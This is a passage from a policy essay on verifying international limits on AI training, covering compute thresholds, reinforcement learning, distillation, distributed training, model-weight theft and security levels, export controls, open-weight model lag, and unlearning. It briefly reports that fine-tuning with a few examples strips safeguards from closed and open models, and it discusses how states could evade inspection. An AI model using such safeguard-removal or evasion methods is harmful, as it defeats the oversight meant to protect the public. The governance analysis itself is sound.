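*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that a country's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that no secret work happens in declared data centres, and that none happens in hidden ones. A country that cheats will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so excellent chip logs would achieve little if nobody was looking for hidden data centres.

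The researchers propose six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so if one failed, the others might still catch a violation.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and models a chip ran | Attackers can probably defeat current versions, and many chips might need replacing |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | The devices and the analysis need more development |
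| Power meters and other sensors, with sample reruns | Whether declared jobs account for all the compute | Forged code or data might pass, and small jobs get lost in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
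| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers need little new technology and could start soonest. Baker and his co-authors expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until research advances substantially. Some parts already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. But a pilot with willing partners is weak evidence of how the technology would hold up against a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

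The scheme also has a minimum size. Baker and colleagues designed it for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is about 10^25 FLOP or more in the table of run sizes. Small jobs can fall within the margin of error. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 3% of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. If inspectors could account for the site's compute only to within 3%, they could not tell from the total whether the run had happened. IAEA inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

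Reserving large training runs for an authority would simplify one of the four tasks, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a company's large model had passed the right safety tests. They would still have to look for hidden data centres and check that declared ones were not being used for large runs.

### Compute as a first filter

Even perfect verification would only establish how much computation someone did, which critics consider a poor measure of danger. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but knows of no better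 measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

Still, compute and capability are related. When a developer does not disclose its training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is fairly close, given how widely training compute varies, but an error that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computing when they answer.

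Defenders reply that compute is only needed to select models for closer examination. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk. It is objective, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. They think tests of dangerous capabilities cannot be the main trigger, because nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of. They would use broader capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. If a new model matched an older one on these tests with less compute, an expert panel could lower the threshold, leaving a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

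This is a good defence of the EU's rule, under which a developer can argue that its large model is harmless and the Commission can extend the rule to a dangerous small one. It is a weaker defence of an international monopoly. If only the authority may train models above a certain size, firms lose even harmless projects above that size but can still pursue dangerous ones below it. The authority could grant exemptions, but it would then have to judge what a model was for or what it could do, which is the kind of judgement the 1946 plan was meant to avoid.

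Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would also make runs harder to find. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The corresponding 90-day run would shrink from 32,000 H100s to about 3,600, close to the smallest that Baker's scheme covers. The authority would also have to take over many more lawful projects. Baker and his co-authors doubt that anyone could hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They would use verification to study the newest models and prepare defences before others caught up.

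### How much warning a run gives

The 1946 consultants expected one to three years' warning. A 90-day training run gives at most 90 days' warning before the base model is finished, and inspectors would need part of that time to notice the run and convince their governments. Shavit's scheme aims to detect a violation within 30 days of the end of the run. By then the violator has the finished model and can copy it to another country.

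The run may also be much shorter. The data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If all its chips worked on one model at 40% of their peak speed, they would complete 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and 10^26 in just over four days. A real run on that many chips would probably be less efficient, but a government that took over such a site might still finish before other countries agreed on a response. The EU's two-week deadline for notification would be far too long.

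Stopping a training run early helps less than stopping a bomb programme early. A country that has enriched half the uranium it needs has no bomb, but a developer halfway through a training run has saved copies of a model that is probably only somewhat weaker than the one it planned. The developer might need to train that model a little more to get the best from it, but this takes far fewer chips.

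Post-training the base model may take weeks or months more. The delay gives other countries more time to respond, but the violator can do this work elsewhere with fewer chips.

Countries would get more warning by watching for the large clusters of chips that such runs need. A hidden site for a run of 10^26 FLOP would need tens of thousands of chips and 45 megawatts of power, which would take at least months to assemble. Inspectors who found the site during construction could raise the alarm before training began. A lawful data centre already has the chips, so it could start an unapproved run without giving inspectors this warning. A country with a declared centrifuge plant can approach a bomb quickly for much the same reason. The authority could gain time by requiring chips that block unapproved runs, but a determined government can probably still defeat the security features these chips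 would depend on.

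## Training that a compute threshold misses

A monopoly on large training runs would contain dangerous AI only if every dangerous model required such a run. Uranium mining was an unavoidable step in making nuclear weapons in 1946, and it still is. Large training runs are less clearly unavoidable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less pre-training, or to do the work in smaller pieces and in other places.

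### Cheaper training

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^24 after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is roughly 100. In general, if the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes

years = 2 ÷ log₁₀ *r*

For a 90-day run, that is the difference between about 32,000 H100s and 320.

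The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, and policy papers such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still relied on it. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year with post-training included, and an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, suggests the rate might be 60-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a lower rate of 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

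| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.8 years |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.1 years |

At the fastest rates, a threshold would be out of date before most countries had ratified the treaty that set it. At the slowest, it would last a decade or two, about as long as the 1946 consultants promised for uranium.

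The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Researchers usually pick a benchmark score and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate over twelve months would give a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more careful version of the method and still got results from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, which it describes as quite unreliable.

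*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains work this way, small runs benefit less from them. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would then also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which would keep its threshold useful for longer.

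The evidence for this is limited, though. The paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusions about larger runs extend the trend to 100,000 times more compute. Better data may also account for much of the progress, and nobody has shown that it helps small runs less than large ones. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Runs grow little in that time, so most of the gains they record would be available without larger runs.

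The rate may also be rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, a tenfold yearly fall would become a hundredfold one, and the two years in the table would shrink to one.

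### Reinforcement learning looks like use

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating many attempts at each task, scoring them, and updating the model. Generating an attempt is inference, the same operation a model runs to answer a customer's question.

Inference can account for most of the training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six, as in pre-training. If the developer learns from every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. But when all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, comparing them teaches the model nothing, and the developer may discard them. If it learns from only one attempt in six, generation accounts for two-thirds. When the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 with volunteers' machines,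 the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Reinforcement learning makes traffic between chips a less reliable sign of training, because small groups of chips can generate attempts separately, as they do when serving customers, and need new weights only now and then. To learn whether a hall full of chips is training a model, an inspector has to find out whether the outputs go to customers or back into training. The 1946 consultants had much the same objection to inspecting national enrichment plants.

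Outside estimates of the number of operations also become less accurate when training uses reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. Over 90 days, 3,200 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed and 2.5 × 10^24 at 10%. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot tell whether the work crossed a threshold between those two figures.

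Developers now do much of their training at this stage. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are more than a thousand times larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

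Different companies can also carry out the two stages. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a Cursor employee's estimate that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the training and Cursor's work for the rest. Suppose the base model had taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor had added 9 × 10^24. Neither company's share would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the finished model, at 1.2 × 10^25, would exceed it.

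Reinforcement learning on long tasks uses compute inefficiently, though. A model may write a million tokens and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information, while in pre-training it learns something from every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training. That information may be more useful, since it concerns whole tasks rather than the next word, but a developer who relies heavily on reinforcement learning will need a lot of compute. This makes the training harder to hide, provided that inspectors count the compute used for it.

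### More computing for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. This doesn't add to the training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes obligations based on inference.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might, with enough inference, match models trained above it. Many techniques for using more inference currently plateau, though in one published test a model's results kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in computing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up when developers began to use more inference, more reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering, though one of its four measures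 showed no acceleration. Because these changes arrived within a few months of each other, it is hard to say how much inference contributes by itself.

Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. At that 13-fold rate, the same score would cost about 2 cents a question a year later.

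*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's abilities, but simply adding inference compute to the training total would not work. A model that uses 37 billion weights for each token and writes a million tokens to solve one problem performs about 7.4 × 10^16 operations. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^25 threshold, so counting one answer has no practical effect. Counting every answer would eventually put any popular chatbot over the threshold, even if all the requests were simple.

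*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a rule that would apply to models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also to models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had post-trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Inspectors could check for particular kinds of post-training, but most new models would probably meet that condition, which would make 10^24 the effective threshold for nearly everyone.

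*The Closing Window* suggests that making a model dangerous may take so much inference that only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. This possibility becomes less reassuring each year as computing prices fall.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, so the small model can reach a similar standard with much less training. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the reduction in compute could be quite different for a modern chatbot.

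Distillation requires someone to train the large model first. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce its abilities, but cannot by itself produce the abilities of a model that nobody has trained. An authority that controlled the largest training runs would therefore still control the source of the abilities that distillation copies.

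But the authority would also want to share the benefits. Under most versions of the plan, it would train the strongest models and let countries and firms use them, and someone could train another model on any answer it sold. The 1946 consultants could lease denatured fuel because using the fuel consumed it, whereas the authority could not take back an answer it had sold. It could limit how many answers each customer received and forbid training on them, but then whether a customer had broken the rules would depend on what it did with text it had bought lawfully.

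### Training across distant sites

Companies can split a large training run across their own linked data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres could share a 10-gigawatt run, though it predicts that developers will first build single sites of several gigawatts. Linked sites of this size would be as conspicuous as other large data centres, and inspectors would mainly have to add up the computation done at each.

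Training runs that pool many small sites over the internet are harder to oversee. In the usual method, every site holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data, and sends the changes to the others to be averaged. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years if sites sent all their changes over home connections after every step. But researchers have found that sites can work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, and that they can compress what they send.

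The largest such run so far produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. On a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

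Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as in the largest conventional runs, but it does not expect internet runs to catch up this decade. Finding enough willing participants is a bigger obstacle than slow connections. Spreading a run across sites also wastes compute. A simple projection suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute for the same result.

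Training runs over the internet are closer to a fixed compute threshold than to the leading models, however. If their compute kept growing 20-fold a year, one would pass 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 less than a year after that. This growth started from almost nothing and could easily slow. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

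A rule that counts total FLOP covers a distributed training run wherever its chips are, but it is hard to notice such a run and decide who is responsible for it. Covenant-72B's organisers worked in the open, but a secret project could be spread among cloud companies that each saw only a part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that this would be difficult to detect unless the companies shared information. *The Closing Window* considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring starts, and asking internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for unusual traffic. Inspectors could check memory or cluster size from the hardware alone, but lower limits would bring many more universities and small firms under inspection.

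### Can better rules save the threshold?

The most direct fix is to count all the training that went into a model, whoever did it. EU law and California's SB 53 already do this to some extent. An inspector would still add up operations without asking what the model was for. But the inspector would need the model's full history, and developers do not always volunteer it. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, and the connection became public only after Moonshot's staff examined the product.

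Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to define. A treaty could count the compute used for every attempt the model generates during training, including those the developer discards. But suppose a company answers customers for six months and then trains a new model on the best conversations. The inference was ordinary business at the time and only later became part of a training run. A rule could count any computation whose output enters training. It would still regulate an act, but inspectors would have to trace data between projects to apply it.

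Cumulative counting also does little to catch small amounts of training that have large effects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal while barely raising its total compute.

A second fix is to lower the threshold on a schedule. Violations would stay easy to define because the limit would always be a number, but whoever set the schedule would have to guess how fast training will become more efficient. If the limit started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^24 after 4.2 years. At Epoch AI's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would fall that far in two. If progress were slower than the schedule, the limit would prohibit firms from doing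 harmless work. An expert panel could adjust the limit instead, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. The panel would judge what was dangerous and inspectors would only enforce the limit, which seems better than asking every inspector to do both. Governments might also try to slow the fall in compute requirements by restricting research into more efficient training.

A low limit will eventually become unenforceable on any schedule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover more compute over time or cover a large share from the start. At some point the unmonitored chips would be enough for a dangerous run, and the authority would have to inspect ordinary businesses or accept the risk.

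In defense of thresholds, most of these methods still start from a model made in a large run. Reinforcement learning needs a capable base model, extra inference needs a finished one, and distillation needs a teacher. Even Cursor, which built two models from Kimi K2.5, is now training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Large runs may therefore remain necessary for new advances for some years, although more efficient training will gradually reduce the compute they need.

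The reply is weaker for capabilities that already exist. Every atomic bomb needs its own uranium, so a country that wants another has to mine more or draw on its stock. But one large training run can supply any number of later models, because people can copy its weights and train new models on its output without using either up.

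## Model weights

An international authority that reserved large training runs for itself would still have to guard the resulting weights. It might therefore also restrict possessing, transferring, and publishing the weights of powerful models.

### Copying weights and stealing uranium

The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and thirteen minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they would take a little over six hours to send over the same connection.

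Someone who steals model weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so accounts like those the IAEA keeps of uranium would show nothing missing, and the developer may never notice the theft. A country also cannot prove that it has given up a model. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a country ships abroad, but they cannot tell from watching it delete a file whether other copies exist.

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them, in five servers of eight, could hold Kimi K3 at one byte per weight. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s.

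| Test | Possessing weights | Transferring weights | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by the act | Yes, if the rule names the models | Yes, if the rule names the models | Yes |
| Unavoidable step | Yes, for running a model on one's own chips | Yes, for anyone who did not train the model | No, because people can also steal or buy weights |
| Visible | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Warning time | Almost none | Hours | Almost none |
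| Useful remainder | Large, if hosted access stays open | Large, if hosted access stays open | Smaller, because outsiders lose models they can alter |

A ban on possessing a model's weights would cover every way of getting them, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. Banning only their publication would be easy to enforce against known companies, but wouldn't prevent theft or private sales. Inspectors could recognise an exact copy of a model from a fingerprint of its weights, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. They would then have to judge whether the altered model was similar enough to the original to count as the same one.

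### How the law treats weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced US export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations of training compute. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them.

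On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The entry for weights formally stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule on chips and data centres removed it, as Morrison Foerster explains. In the text of the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced the earlier one.

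The US government can still restrict particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the models had not previously been under export controls and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

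The order raised the question of what counts as exporting a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone the weights probably releases the technology, but answering their prompts probably does not, because the user never sees the weights. The government might reply that foreign developers can distil a competing model from the answers, but the article notes that US rules do not treat "theoretical or potential access" to a technology as a release. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar distinction in older practice, which treated offering software for download abroad as an export but not letting foreigners use it on an American server.

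The distinction between transferring a model's weights and selling access to the model would suit an international authority quite well. The authority could keep the weights and sell access, and a transfer of weights would be a violation whatever the recipient planned to do with them. Publication of weights is harder to control this way, because US export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

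The White House finalised a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models in August 2026, but it also apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models. The Treasury secretary has said that sanctions over Chinese open models are "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

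The EU is somewhat stricter. Its AI Act exempts publishers of open-weight models from some paperwork, but normally not for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Keeping weights from thieves

A developer that wants to keep its weights private has to protect them from criminals, its own staff and foreign governments. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, explains how. It calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because a thief who gets them benefits from all the data, algorithms and compute that went into the model. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. The RAND report also defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop.

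| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

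RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and prepare for disloyal staff. Level 5 was not achievable when the report came out, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

A simple defence is to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. At 10 megabits a second, copying out a terabyte would take more than nine days, but the same connection could still deliver about 200 answers of a thousand words each every second, because text takes up so little space. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They do not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a thief could hide a slow transfer among ordinary traffic, but they give security staff days to notice instead of hours.

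Developers don't publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. By this one person's guess, most are two or three levels short of what they would need against a determined major state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that laboratories' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development, and that most publicly known leading Chinese models have no protection because their weights are already public.

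An authority that trained the world's strongest models would be an obvious target for the attackers at level 5. It would also have trouble guarding against seizure. The 1946 plan did this by spreading assets among countries, but every country that hosted a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from. If the authority kept the weights in one country, that country's government could seize the only copy.

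### How far open-weight models lag

For published models, the relevant measure is how long they take to match the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown because no better open-weight model has appeared since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

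Other estimates run from about four to seven months.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
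| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyber ability, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cyber ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it only got as far as one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

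The lag gives governments perhaps three to seven months of warning between the day a closed model shows a dangerous ability and the day anyone can download a model with the same ability. The 1946 consultants instead measured warning from a violation to a bomb. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so governments would have somewhat longer to prepare if developers told them what their unreleased models can do.

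A few months of warning is enough to repair some of the software flaws that a new model can find, but far too little to negotiate a treaty or even pass a law. The EU took about three years to pass its AI Act. The warning period also ends when the weights are published. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of its hacking ability. An authority with the power to stop a release would have had those two weeks to act, and after that could only have tried to limit the damage.

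Epoch AI found in August 2025 that smaller models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, counting the chips in data centres will not reveal who is running models as capable as the previous year's best.

### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted ones cannot fully replace. According to AISI, a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it because nobody can change or withdraw it. AISI also notes that some safety research needs the weights themselves. Tech Policy Press adds that open models promote competition by letting businesses adapt them to specialised uses.

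Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to model weights can reduce safety. Only 39 countries host large public cloud sites, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. For much of the rest of the world, downloading someone else's weights is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company does not control. If governments block this route without offering a supervised one, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor them. A survey cited in the paper found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

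Another Just Security article makes a similar argument about American policy. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a leading model from scratch, so they will build on open ones. If the United States stopped publishing open models, users would move to Chinese ones, and Chinese progress would probably not slow.

Gomes also disputes that closed models are much safer. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented one experiment cited in the paper, in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to remove a closed model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

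Critics of openness reasonably reply that OpenAI can inspect what customers upload, close their accounts and repair the flaw, whereas a publisher of open weights can do none of this once someone has downloaded a copy. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that open weights support research and broaden access, but stress that nobody can recall them. AISI likewise describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible.

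The displacement argument is more persuasive against a ban by one country than against an international one. If the United States acts alone, users can switch to Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM. If China agreed to the same rule, users would have no equally strong new model to switch to, although every model already published would remain available. Gomes's evidence also comes mostly from cases of chip smuggling and office workers using forbidden chatbots, and it is hard to infer from either how people would behave if the strongest models were never published. The evidence does support Gomes's condition that a restriction should come with a supervised alternative. An authority could provide one by selling cheap access to its own models, though its customers would still depend on servers they don't control.

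Some positions fall between a ban on open models and complete freedom. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. In 2024, NTIA, a US government agency, advised officials to gather evidence on open models and compare it with set thresholds before deciding whether to restrict them. This approach is sensible as long as someone tests each model before its weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) warns that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

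### Can anyone denature a model?

Much of the dispute would disappear if developers could publish a model that was useful but lacked dangerous knowledge. The 1946 consultants similarly hoped that denaturing would leave reactor fuel usable for power but hard to use in bombs.

Developers safeguard most published models by training them to refuse certain requests, which leaves the knowledge in the weights. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can undo such safeguards in minutes. Some models have few safeguards to undo. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

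A more ambitious approach, unlearning, tries to delete the knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a leading method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In a model with 7 billion weights, the method lowered the score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

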